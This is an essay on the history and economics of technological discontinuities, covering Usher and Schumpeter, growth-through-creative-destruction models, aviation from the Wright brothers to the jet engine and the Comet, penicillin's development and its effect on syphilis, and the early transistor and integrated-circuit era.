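The people who solved such problems did more than imitate Bessemer. Usher complained that historians often treat the spread of a technology as copying, even though the engineers and managers involved have to do a good deal that is new. Rosenberg later criticised Schumpeter on similar grounds.

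Usher found it strange that British pig iron production had grown along a fairly smooth curve despite so many major inventions. He thought this was because insights occur partly by chance, and their effects even out over a large field and a long period. The smooth curve is weaker evidence for small steps than he suggested, because production figures measure how much iron people made, not how good the best process was. A smooth total can contain large jumps. He also had no way of measuring the size of an insight.

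Usher was closer to Schumpeter on the economic effects. He wrote that the spread of new techniques through the world economy was "certainly not a smooth process". For example, railways opened the American prairies to wheat farming, and by 1878 the grain was reaching Europe and devastating farmers there.

### Two views of one process

The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, published Usher's paper beside *Innovation and Capital Formation in Some American Industries* (1955) by W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Maclaurin used Schumpeter's approach and said that it and Usher's were complementary. He compared Usher's view of invention to looking at a river from so high up that the dams and waterfalls disappear, and thought it "equally valid" to look at the waterfalls.

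Maclaurin's own cases show how a product can arrive suddenly after its technology has been available for years. He believed that General Electric could have introduced fluorescent lighting in the late 1920s, when the basic research already existed. The company waited until the end of the 1930s because its patents on ordinary light bulbs were still making comfortable profits. He also thought commercial television had been technically possible in 1930. Maclaurin admitted that he could not prove the claim about lighting, and both products needed expensive development before they worked well. If he was right, when these products appeared depended on managers at least as much as on engineers.

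Maclaurin also offered a partial answer to Kuznets's question about why a successful entrepreneur would pause. An inventor such as Edwin Land could move from polarised sunglasses to instant cameras fairly easily, but an innovator such as Henry Ford had to build factories, an organisation and a market, and would then probably spend years developing what he had created. This explains why one person or firm might pause, but not why pioneers in unrelated industries would all pause together, as Schumpeter's cycles require.

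Irving Siegel, an economist who commented on the paper, thought that innovations generally did not cluster. General Electric made much more than lamps, and a large firm usually has many ideas at different stages of development. He wrote that overlapping bursts of innovation could form a continuous whole, "even as short fibers make a long thread". Where innovations did cluster, he suspected that wars were a better explanation than a fifty-year cycle.

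Maclaurin's attempt to identify the next wave illustrates Schumpeter's warning about forecasting. He thought private aeroplanes and helicopters might drive investment in the 1950s and 1960s, since most of the basic science was complete, but he said this would depend on someone with the vision of Henry Ford. No mass market for private flying followed.

### How many jumps make a smooth total

Economists later modeled creative destruction mathematically. The best-known version is *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992) by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics for this work. In their model, firms hire researchers to try to improve a product. Successes arrive at random, at an average rate of *λn* a year, where *n* is the amount of research and *λ* is its productivity. Each success improves the product by a fixed proportion,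 and the successful firm replaces the previous producer and keeps the market until another firm succeeds.

The threat of displacement reduces the reward for innovating. If the winner earns a profit of *π* a year and the interest rate is *r*, the innovation is worth

*V* = *π* / (*r* + *λn*).

With a profit of £10 million a year and an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent monopoly would be worth £200 million. If a rival succeeds once every ten years on average, *λn* is 0.1 and the value falls to about £67 million. Firms therefore gain less from doing research now when they expect more of it in the future.

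This model is simpler than Schumpeter's theory, with no bank credit, no rare type of person and no clustering of imitators. In its basic version, only one industry makes improvements, so the whole economy jumps whenever a researcher succeeds. The result is very different with many industries.

Suppose an economy consists of *N* equally large industries. In each, an innovation raises productivity by 20 per cent about once every ten years, at random and independently of the others. Average growth is then 2 per cent a year, however many industries there are. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from that average, is 20 × √(0.1/*N*) percentage points.

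| Industries | Average number of jumps a year | Growth within one standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 to 4% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.4 to 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.8 to 2.2% |

A single industry would not grow at all in about nine years out of ten, and would grow by 20 per cent in the other. A thousand such industries together would grow by close to 2 per cent every year, although all of that growth would come from jumps. Someone could predict the total quite accurately without knowing which industry would jump next.

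The calculation depends on the jumps being independent. Suppose instead that the thousand industries form ten equal groups, and that the industries in each group jump together because they rely on the same technology. Annual growth then varies as much as it would with only ten industries, typically between 0 and 4 per cent. Schumpeter's cycles required industries to jump together in roughly this way, and Kuznets complained that Schumpeter had not shown why they should. A general purpose technology such as electricity could cause this, but only if many industries adopted it at about the same time.

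## 1903–1958: Aviation

On 17 December 1903 the American brothers Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights in a powered aeroplane near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Aircraft then gained speed and range fairly steadily for half a century, through many small advances of the kind Usher described. Yet in 1919 an aircraft raised the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by an amount that would have taken ships centuries at their previous rate of progress.

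### What the Wright brothers solved

The Wrights borrowed much from earlier experimenters. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who died in a glider crash in 1896, had published tables of the lift of curved wings. Octave Chanute, an American railway engineer, had braced a biplane glider like a bridge. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, which works only for a small, light craft.

The Wright brothers thought control was the main unsolved problem. Their pilot could bank the aircraft by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and could raise or lower the nose with a small wing at the front. When their 1902 glider slid sideways in turns, they added a movable rudder.

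They also had to correct the data they had inherited. Experimenters calculated lift as

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* the airspeed, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The usual value of *k*, 0.005, came from a 1759 paper by John Smeaton, who later improved Newcomen's engine. After their 1901 glider produced about a third of the expected lift, the Wrights worked out from their own flights that *k* was close to 0.0033. The old value overstated lift by half. They then tested up to two hundred model wings in a home-made wind tunnel to find better shapes.

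Theories of ship propellers gave the Wright brothers little help, so they treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral. Their propellers turned roughly three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust. According to a textbook published by AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society, they asked manufacturers for an 8-horsepower engine weighing 180 pounds, but nobody had one. Orville and the mechanic Charlie Taylor built an engine that gave 12 horsepower and weighed 200 pounds.

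Power alone would not have been enough for flight. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a 52-horsepower engine that weighed about as much as the Wrights' engine, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice in late 1903.

The Wrights' first aeroplane had no practical use. It carried only its pilot, took off from a rail into a strong headwind, and averaged about 10 miles per hour over the ground. A gust wrecked it after the fourth flight. Two years later, an improved version flew 24 miles in circles over a field in Ohio.

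### From the Flyer to the DC-3

The distances below for 1903 to 1927 are those of notable flights, and the later ones are approximate maximum ranges.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed, mph | Distance, miles | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 30 | 0.16 | Pilot |
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 37 | 24 | Pilot |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | 120 | 1,900 | Crew of two |
| 1927 | *Spirit of St. Louis* | 108 | 3,600 | Pilot |
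| 1933 | Boeing 247 | 190 | 750 | 10 passengers |
| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 190 | 1,500 | 21 passengers |

The long-distance aircraft of 1919 and 1927 carried fuel in place of passengers. According to Airways, airliners of the period landed often to refuel and flew low because their cabins were unpressurised. They were noisy, cold and expensive.

Going faster was difficult because the power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Engineers therefore had to reduce drag as well as build more powerful engines. They replaced two fabric-covered wings and their bracing wires with a single metal wing whose skin carried part of the load. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), an American government research body, developed a ring-shaped cover that reduced the drag of an air-cooled engine without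 overheating it. Retractable wheels removed another source of drag.

Some of these improvements were useful only in combination with others. A small wing suits fast flight but gives too little lift for a slow landing, so designers added flaps that extend from its rear edge. A propeller with fixed blades can suit take-off or cruising, but not both. The Boeing 247 had fixed blades at first and struggled to take off from high airfields, until Boeing fitted blades whose angle the pilot could change.

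The DC-3 combined all these features, most of which had already appeared on its predecessor, the 14-seat DC-2. Douglas made the body wider and added seats at little extra operating cost. C. R. Smith, the president of American Airlines, said it was the first aircraft that could make money just by carrying passengers. The cost per seat had been falling for years. If Smith was right, the DC-3 produced a threshold effect by bringing that cost below what passengers would pay.

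### The Atlantic in 1919

In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. The fastest liners then travelled at about 26 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) gives the flight's average speed as 106 knots and calculates a discontinuity of about 350 years.

Grace (2020), in her summary of AI Impacts' findings, explains this as a threshold effect. An aircraft could not compete for the record until it could fly roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was 30 miles per hour, equal to the average speed of the record-holding liner of 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Instead, aircraft became faster for another sixteen years before they had the range to cross, so all of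 that progress appeared in the Atlantic record at once.

The English Channel is a useful comparison with the Atlantic because it is only about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point. Louis Blériot flew across it in 1909 at about 40 miles per hour, when the fastest steamers on the route made about 25. Aircraft had the range to cross the Channel ten years before they could cross the Atlantic, and the jump in speed was less than twofold instead of fourfold.

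The size of the Atlantic jump depends on how one extrapolates the earlier trend. AI Impacts lists the steamship *Oregon* at 18.6 knots in 1884. If liners gained the same number of knots each year from then until 1909, the 1919 flight was about 260 years ahead of the trend. If they gained the same percentage each year, it was about 95 years ahead. The jump is large either way, in large part because ships were improving so slowly.

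A forecaster who tracked aircraft instead of ships could have anticipated the first transatlantic flight. The Wrights' longest flight rose from 24 miles in October 1905 to 77 miles at the end of 1908, doubling about every two years. At that rate, aircraft would have been able to cross the Atlantic around 1917. Two flights by one team are weak evidence of a trend, but the estimate is only two years earlier than the actual crossing in 1919. The *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for the crossing in 1913, then suspended it during the First World War.

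### The limits of propellers and piston engines

By the 1930s, propeller aircraft were approaching a speed limit. The tip of a propeller blade spins while moving forwards with the aircraft, so it nears the speed of sound long before the aircraft does. The air then compresses sharply around the tip, drag rises, and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power.

The engines had also become extremely complicated. NASA's *Engines and Innovation* (2023), a history of the agency's engine laboratory in Cleveland, describes how one improvement required another. Designers added cylinders to increase power, and *superchargers* to compress the thin air at high altitude before it entered the engine. The additional heat then required better cooling. The Wright R-3350, which powered the B-29 bomber, leaked oil, overheated and caught fire in flight, and it caused a prototype of the bomber to crash in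 1943.

Most engine experts still expected progress to come from improving the same design. In 1933 Roy Fedden, a leading British engine designer, predicted no radical change and thought any new type of engine would probably appear in cars first.

In a *turbojet*, a spinning compressor squeezes the incoming air, and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas turns a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back, pushing the aircraft forwards without a propeller. Inventors had long known the principle, but their compressors and turbines wasted too much energy.

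A simplified example shows how a modest improvement in the turbine and compressor can turn a useless engine into a working one. Suppose a perfect turbine would produce 200 units of work and a perfect compressor would need 100. If each is only 70 per cent efficient, the turbine produces 140 units and the compressor needs 143, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 80 per cent, the turbine produces 160 and the compressor needs 125, which leaves 35 for useful work.

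In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the American National Bureau of Standards concluded that, at 250 miles per hour, a jet would burn five times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller, and he recommended no further research. But jets become more efficient at higher speeds. If an engine throws gas backwards at speed *u* while the aircraft flies at speed *v*, the share of the energy added to the gas that moves the aircraft is about 2/(1 + *u*/*v*). With an exhaust speed of 1,200 miles per hour, this is 34 per cent at 250 miles per hour and 67 per cent at 600. Buckingham's objection was therefore much stronger for the aircraft of his day than for the faster ones that jets would make possible.

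### Whittle, von Ohain and Constant's idea

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft as a cadet in 1928. According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002), he wanted to find a way to fly fast, far and high. In 1929 he thought of using a turbine to produce a jet.

Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, explains why he rejected the usual pessimism. He believed that engineers could make compressors and turbines much more efficient, and that flight would help because cold air at high altitude improves the engine's efficiency and the aircraft's forward motion does part of the compressing.

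The Air Ministry and the firms Whittle approached turned him down, and he let his 1930 patent lapse. In 1936 two former officers helped him set up a company, Power Jets, with £2,000. He wanted a single compressor wheel to raise the air to four times its original pressure, though he knew of none that had exceeded two and a half. He was counting on 80 per cent efficiency from it, but critics thought he would be lucky to get 65.

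Whittle's jet engine first ran on 12 April 1937. It repeatedly accelerated out of control, and Whittle recalled that people nearby ran away. By August it had reached 13,600 of a planned 17,750 revolutions per minute, but the compressor performed far below expectations and the fuel burned badly. In Germany, Hans von Ohain had independently developed a similar engine, which powered the first turbojet flight in August 1939. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

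The historian Edward Constant argued in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) that such changes can begin before the old technology has failed. Engineers may conclude from scientific theory that it will fail under future conditions, or that something else will work much better. Constant called this a *presumptive anomaly*. In his account, advances in aerodynamics showed that aircraft could fly faster than any propeller could drive them.

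The NASA history disputes this, finding little evidence that either inventor was responding to the problem of propeller tips. Both men came from outside the tradition of car and aircraft engines, and they wanted a simple engine suited to flight. Leading aerodynamicists discussed supersonic flight at a congress in Rome in 1935, but engine manufacturers took no notice, though von Ohain later said "it should have scared the hell out of them".

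Constant's idea seems to fit Whittle better than von Ohain. Whittle designed his first engine for an aircraft flying at 600 miles per hour at about 70,000 feet. He foresaw that the piston engine and propeller would fail there, though he was more concerned about altitude than about propeller tips. Von Ohain mainly disliked the weight and vibration of piston engines.

The jet engine also had more in common with older engines than its reputation suggests. Both inventors began with a centrifugal compressor, the type already common in aircraft superchargers. When the United States obtained Whittle's design in 1941, the Army gave it to a General Electric division that made superchargers driven by exhaust gas. The company already had alloys that could withstand the heat.

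### The 1940 committee

Rosenberg uses the jet engine as an example of how badly experts can underestimate later improvements. He writes that in 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences concluded that gas turbines were impractical for aircraft. It expected them to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed just over one. Within a year, the British were running a gas turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

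The committee's report appears to be the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), written for the Navy. In *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion*, Simpson and Sawyer (1950) say that the committee's advice was favourable and that it recommended the Navy build and test a gas turbine. They also put the steam machinery of a typical destroyer at 16 pounds per horsepower. A gas turbine weighing 15 pounds per horsepower would therefore have been acceptable in a ship, though too heavy for an aircraft.

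The figure of 0.4 pounds per horsepower also needs some caution, because a jet's useful power depends on its speed. Whittle's first flight engine weighed about 700 pounds and gave about 850 pounds of thrust. At 240 miles per hour, that thrust is equivalent to 544 horsepower, or 1.3 pounds of engine per horsepower. At 600 miles per hour, it would be equivalent to 1,360 horsepower, or 0.5 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg's source probably calculated the power differently.

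The committee was still badly wrong about weight. By 1950 Simpson and Sawyer considered 2 pounds per horsepower a conservative figure for a ship's gas turbine. Secrecy had made the error more likely. When the committee reported in June 1940, von Ohain's engine had already flown and Whittle's had been running for three years, but American officials knew very little about either.

### The Comet

The British company de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet, which began carrying passengers in May 1952. It flew at nearly 500 miles per hour, and its cabin held almost twice the pressure of earlier airliners so that it could cruise at up to 40,000 feet. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of changes, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later, another broke up near Naples with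 21 people on board.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough suspected *metal fatigue*, in which repeated loads slowly enlarge small cracks. They put a Comet's body in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. Water was safer than air because it does not expand violently when a container bursts. The cabin split after the equivalent of just over 3,000 flights, including about 1,200 real flights before the test. The crack had started at the corner of an opening, where stress was far higher than the designers had calculated. The Royal Navy recovered much of the Elba wreck from the seabed, and the aircraft's roof had failed from a similar crack beside a window for a radio aerial.

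Engineers had known about fatigue since the early railways, and de Havilland had tested for it. A test section of the Comet's cabin survived about 18,000 pressure cycles, but the Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 flights. The company had loaded the test section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to cracks than the metal in an ordinary Comet. The engineers discovered their mistake only through airline service, an example of what Rosenberg called learning by using.

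De Havilland redesigned the aircraft with thicker skin and rounder windows. The new version began flying across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707. The first Comet had entered service more than six years before the 707, but almost all of that lead was gone. Boeing eventually built more than 850 of the 707, against about 110 Comets of all versions. Fatigue was probably not the only reason for the difference, since the 707 was faster and carried about twice as many people.

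### Which measures jumped

The jet engine produced no large jump in official speed records when it first appeared. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until the mid-1950s. A German piston-engined aircraft held the record at 469 miles per hour in 1939, and a British jet raised it to 606 in 1945, which was only about two years ahead of the trend.

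The one discontinuity of more than ten years came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the speed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. AI Impacts counts this as 19 years of progress because it assumes a steady gain in miles per hour. Assuming constant percentage growth from the Wright Flyer onwards would reduce the jump to about five years. The rate of progress also changed, with the record rising by an average of 129 miles per hour each year from 1956 to 1965.

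Propeller aircraft produced further jumps in the Atlantic record, of 19 years in 1938 and 25 years in 1945. AI Impacts lists no jump for the arrival of jet airliners in the 1950s.

Passenger air travel grew slowly after Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919, four times as fast as a liner. The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026) says that air travel took more than two decades after the first passenger services to become mainstream. Regular transatlantic flights by pressurised airliners began in 1945, with two stops and about 11 hours in the air, according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Aircraft began to carry more people across the Atlantic than ships only in the late 1950s, nearly forty years after Alcock and Brown's flight.

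## 1928–1950s: Antibiotics

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, found a culture plate on which bacteria were dissolving around a patch of mould. The mould produced penicillin, but for more than a decade the substance was too impure, unstable and scarce to treat serious illness, and other drugs against infection came into use in the meantime. Americans could not buy penicillin from an ordinary pharmacy until March 1945. It nevertheless has a reputation as one of medicine's most sudden breakthroughs, which it probably deserves on some measures.

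### Fleming's broth

In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming recalled that for bacteriologists of his generation it was "commonplace" to see one microbe stop the growth of another. This particular mould stood out for its strength. In *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, Fleming (1929) compared it with pyocyanase, an older bacterial product that stopped the bacteria most sensitive to it at concentrations of 33 to 60 per cent. The broth in which Fleming's mould had grown stopped staphylococci, which cause boils and blood poisoning, at 0.2 per cent or less, and it did a rabbit no more harm than plain broth.

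The same paper shows why no drug followed. The broth lost most of its power within two weeks at room temperature. It also worked slowly, taking more than four and a half hours to kill all the staphylococci in a test tube. In animals it soon disappeared from the blood, and according to AnimalResearch.info's *Penicillin protects mice against infection*, this and its slow action persuaded Fleming that penicillin would be useful only as an antiseptic for surface infections. The use he demonstrated most fully was clearing unwanted bacteria from laboratory cultures so that he could isolate the ones penicillin did not affect.

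Neither Fleming's assistants nor the biochemist Harold Raistrick could purify penicillin. In the 1930s, a few doctors tried the crude broth on eye infections, with some success. The earliest surviving records of such treatment are Cecil Paine's, which Wainwright and Swan describe in *C.G. Paine and the earliest surviving clinical records of penicillin therapy*.

### Oxford and the first patients

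In 1939 the pathologist Howard Florey and the biochemists Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley began serious work on penicillin at Oxford. Their main difficulty was extracting it from the broth. In acid, penicillin moves from water into solvents such as ether or amyl acetate and leaves many impurities behind, but acid also destroys it quickly. Heatley's apparatus therefore acidified the cooled broth only seconds before it met the solvent. The team then moved the penicillin back into nearly neutral water and passed it through a column of alumina powder, which separated it from an impurity that caused fever.

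In 1940 Florey showed that penicillin protected mice against a deadly streptococcal infection. *Further Observations on Penicillin* (Abraham, Chain and colleagues, 1941) reported on its use in people. A hundred litres of broth yielded about one gram of usable material, which contained only a third of the original penicillin. The laboratory planned to process 500 litres a week, enough for about five grams.

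The first patient in the paper was a 43-year-old policeman with abscesses on his face and scalp and infected lungs. He had not improved on sulphapyridine, one of the *sulphonamides*, synthetic drugs that doctors already used against bacteria. He began receiving penicillin on 12 February 1941 and was strikingly better within a day. Abraham and colleagues recovered some of the drug from his urine and injected it again, but the supply ran out after five days. His condition held for ten days, then worsened, and he died on 15 March. He had also received blood transfusions, so the team could not tell how much of the improvement was due to penicillin.

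A later case was more convincing. A 14-year-old boy had a staphylococcal infection of the blood and hip, and 64 grams of another sulphonamide had helped him little. He received 17.2 grams of penicillin over two weeks and recovered. At the laboratory's rate of extraction, that much penicillin would require about 1,700 litres of broth, or more than three weeks of planned production, although some of it was recovered from his urine.

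Six patients received penicillin by vein or by mouth, and another four received it as eye drops or an eye bath. All ten improved. Two of the six later died: the policeman and a small boy whose infection had almost cleared when a damaged artery burst. Five of the six had already received other drugs without lasting benefit, so they probably did not all improve on their own. Because the trial had no comparison group, it could not show what proportion of patients penicillin would save.

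### From ceramic vessels to 10,000-gallon tanks

British chemical companies were fully occupied with the war, so in the summer of 1941 Florey and Heatley took the mould to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that specialised in fermentation. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* describes the problems that researchers there and in the drug companies had to solve.

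The mould's food was the easiest thing to improve. Andrew Moyer, who worked on mould nutrition, added corn steep liquor, a waste product of cornstarch manufacture that the laboratory had been trying to find a use for. By 26 November 1941 he and Heatley had raised the penicillin yield tenfold, according to the Agricultural Research Service's *The Rescue of Penicillin*. Milk sugar then doubled it.

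The next limit was space. At Oxford the mould grew as a skin on top of the broth, and too little air reached the bottom if the broth was more than two centimetres deep. Doubling the output therefore meant doubling the number of vessels. A deep tank, stirred and supplied with air throughout, would have avoided this, but Fleming's mould made only traces of penicillin when submerged.

Researchers needed a different strain, but few moulds made penicillin. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that only one strain other than Fleming's produced it in the mycologist Charles Thom's collection of 1,000 *Penicillium* strains. The Peoria staff found a strain that worked tolerably well under the surface, and then a much better one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a local market. The cantaloupe strain produced six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Other laboratories used X-rays and ultraviolet light to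 create mutants that yielded still more.

Deep tanks brought further problems. The air had to be sterile, because some bacteria destroy penicillin, and bubbling air through corn steep liquor produced a lot of foam. This was another technical imbalance, since the ingredient that had improved the yield now interfered with the air supply. The drug company Squibb controlled the foam with an anti-foaming chemical. The tanks also needed new cooling and mixing equipment. Engineers could build on Pfizer's long experience of making citric acid by fermentation, and The Chemical Engineer's *Pfizer's Penicillin Pioneers* traces the deep-tank method to that industry.

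Purification could still lose two-thirds of the penicillin, as at Oxford. Companies reduced these losses by extracting the drug at low temperatures and freeze-drying it under vacuum.

Some firms worried that chemists would soon learn to synthesise penicillin and make fermentation plants worthless. The American government reduced the risk by choosing 21 companies for a joint programme and giving them priority for building materials. On 1 March 1944 Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for large-scale deep-tank production. The industry's largest tanks held 10,000 gallons, the volume of nearly 38,000 of the one-litre Oxford vessels.

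The American Chemical Society gives the following output and prices for the United States. The last column is output divided by 1.2 million units, the dose that John Mahoney, a government doctor, used in 1943 to cure early syphilis.

| Year | Output, billion units | Price per 100,000 units | Equivalent syphilis treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | $20 | 17,500 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | – | 1.4 million |
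| 1945 | over 6,800 | – | 5.7 million |
| 1949 | 133,229 | under $0.10 | 111 million |

Penicillin output rose almost eightyfold in a year, then fourfold, and then roughly doubled each year until 1949. HistoryNet gives slightly different figures for 1944 and 1945, but the pattern is the same. The penicillin for one of Mahoney's treatments would have cost $240 in 1943 and less than $1.20 in 1949.

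The eightyfold rise began from almost nothing. By June 1942, American companies had made only enough penicillin to treat about eleven patients. Older measures, such as the share of patients cured or the number who died, are a better test of whether penicillin was a discontinuity in medicine.

### Salvarsan and the sulphonamides

Drugs that cured bacterial infections existed before penicillin. In 1910 the German scientist Paul Ehrlich introduced Salvarsan, an arsenic compound for treating syphilis. *Why Do Antibiotics Exist?* calls it the world's first antibacterial. Until then, doctors had usually treated syphilis with mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have helped them. In 1935 Gerhard Domagk showed that Prontosil, a red dye, worked against streptococcal infections. Prontosil was the first sulphonamide and was highly effective against puerperal fever, a major cause of death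 after childbirth.

Sulphapyridine acted on the bacteria that cause most pneumonia, and Fleming co-wrote a study of this in 1939. The American Chemical Society therefore seems to overstate the case in its history when it says that there was no effective treatment for infections such as pneumonia before penicillin.

The sulphonamides had serious limits. Pus and damaged tissue blocked their action, so they did little for heavily infected wounds. Abraham and colleagues found that saturated solutions of two sulphonamides did not completely stop staphylococci from growing on a test plate, while penicillin had a clear effect even when diluted 500,000 times.

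When earlier drugs such as Salvarsan and Prontosil are included, the treatment of infection improved in several large steps over about 35 years, and each step helped most against different bacteria. How sudden penicillin looks therefore depends on the infection and how good its previous treatment was. A forecaster in 1940 who knew about Salvarsan and Prontosil had some reason to expect another important drug, but not to expect it from a mould.

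### Syphilis in the United States

*Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (AI Impacts, 2020) is the most careful attempt to measure whether penicillin brought a sudden jump in progress against syphilis. It uses four measures for the United States and is part of AI Impacts' wider search for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

| Measure | Largest jump |
|---|---|
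| Reported cases, 1941–2008 | 4 years of progress, in 1944 |
| Death rate, 1916–2015 | 5 years of progress, around 1940 |
| Cure rate among patients who completed treatment | Probably none |
| Cost of treatment, including time and side effects | Probably no large jump, but not measured |

Cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years. But the data begin in 1941, which leaves only three years from which to estimate the earlier trend.

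The series for deaths is much longer. Its steepest fall came about two years before American companies had made enough penicillin for even ten people, so penicillin cannot have caused it. The Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, launched a national campaign of testing, clinics and public education in 1938, which may explain some of the fall. AI Impacts found the timing strange and thought it might have misunderstood something.

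Untreated syphilis usually takes many years to kill, so even a perfect cure for new infections would have reduced deaths gradually. The lack of a sudden drop in deaths is good evidence that penicillin's effect on public health was spread over years, but we can infer little from it about how much better the drug was than the old treatment.

Penicillin did not have a higher cure rate for syphilis than the older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, had among patients who completed it. Studies reported that the older drugs cured more than 90 per cent of those patients. Penicillin at first cleared the signs of infection from the blood of 85 per cent of patients after eleven months, and later of only 60 per cent. But the older treatment took about a year and had dangerous side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients stayed long enough to receive the minimum curative dose. Penicillin took about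 eight days, so nearly everyone could finish the treatment.

If these figures are right, the older drugs cured about 23 of every 100 patients who started treatment, and penicillin cured 60 to 85. If we generously assume that the older drugs' cure rate rose steadily from zero in 1910 to 23 in 1943, penicillin brought between 50 and 90 years of progress at once. An earlier AI Impacts post, *Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015), made a similar argument and suggested at least thirty years. The 2020 study was more doubtful, because Salvarsan had itself been an enormous advance on mercury.

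All these estimates are uncertain. The one-quarter figure comes from a single study, definitions of a cure may differ between reports, and some patients who stopped treatment early may have recovered anyway. Grace was puzzled that so many people abandoned treatment for a disease that could kill them. A large jump in the share of patients cured still seems more likely than not, even though cases and deaths fell without one.

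### Would another infection give a different answer?

Grace chose syphilis only because penicillin cures it. A discontinuity was hard to find there because doctors already had a drug that worked if patients could tolerate it. Staphylococcal blood poisoning would be a better candidate because it can kill within weeks, so a cure would show up quickly in the death rate. *Drugs That Changed Society*, a review of early antibiotics, also reports that doctors had no drug for staphylococcal infections in the first decades of the twentieth century. The cases of the Oxford patients suggest that the sulphonamides had done little to change this by 1941.

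Results from ten patients cannot establish a national death rate, though. A proper test would need data on yearly deaths from staphylococcal infection for several decades before 1944, and the AI Impacts study covers only syphilis. The jump would probably be smaller for streptococcal infections, because Prontosil could already cure them in the 1930s.

Some doctors experienced the change as sudden. *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology* quotes one who recalled, "One day we could not save lives, or hardly any lives", and said that the next day they could, across many diseases. The change could still have been more gradual nationally. A single delivery could take a hospital from no penicillin to enough of it, but hospitals got their first deliveries at different times. In 1944 the US Army received 85 per cent of American output, and in Britain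 the public could not buy penicillin until June 1946.

### Resistance

Researchers knew that bacteria could become resistant to penicillin before they knew how to mass-produce it. Abraham and colleagues grew staphylococci in gradually increasing amounts of the drug. After nine weeks the bacteria tolerated about 30 times the original dose, and after another seven weeks a thousand times. Abraham and Chain had already discovered that some other bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin. In his Nobel lecture, Fleming warned against misusing the drug, as ReAct's *The discovery of antibiotics* recounts.

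These experiments could not show how serious resistance would be in practice, because its spread depended on how many people took penicillin. The resistant staphylococci at Oxford grew more slowly than ordinary ones, which might have suggested that they would not spread far, but penicillin removes the sensitive bacteria that would otherwise compete with them. Resistance became a practical problem only after hospitals began using penicillin routinely. Unlike steam and jet engines, penicillin became less effective as more people used it, and some later antibiotics only restored doctors' ability to cure infections they had been able to cure before.

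## 1945–2005: Computing and the delay in productivity

After 1945, the cost of a calculation fell faster than the cost of any other good or service on record, but American productivity grew unusually slowly from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. Engineers kept improving computers, but firms took decades to reorganise their work around them. Economists still disagree about how much of the slow growth this delay explains.

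### From vacuum tubes to microprocessors

Historians usually count ENIAC, which the American army unveiled in 1946, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It used vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts and so work far faster than the relays in earlier machines, whose metal contacts had to move. ENIAC was more than 100 feet long and had 18,000 tubes. Rosenberg points out that any device relying on so many tubes at once was bound to be unreliable. If each tube lasted an average of 18,000 hours, or about two years of continuous running, one would fail about every hour.

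Researchers at Bell Labs first got a transistor to work in December 1947. It does the same job as a vacuum tube in a small piece of solid material, uses little power and has no hot filament to burn out. But the first transistors were delicate and varied from one to the next, and they needed crystals much purer than any industry had ever made. Bell Labs learned to purify germanium by moving a narrow molten zone along a bar, which swept the impurities to one end. Germanium transistors worked badly when hot, so manufacturers later changed to silicon, which melts at a higher temperature and is harder to purify. Transistors entered computers only between 1953 and 1956.

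Once transistors were cheap and reliable, wiring became the next limit. Workers had to connect thousands of separate parts, and any bad joint could stop the machine. In 1958 and 1959, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found ways to make the parts and their connections together on one piece of material, creating the *integrated circuit*, or chip. Fairchild's method left an oxide layer on the silicon that protected the transistors and insulated the metal connections laid over them.

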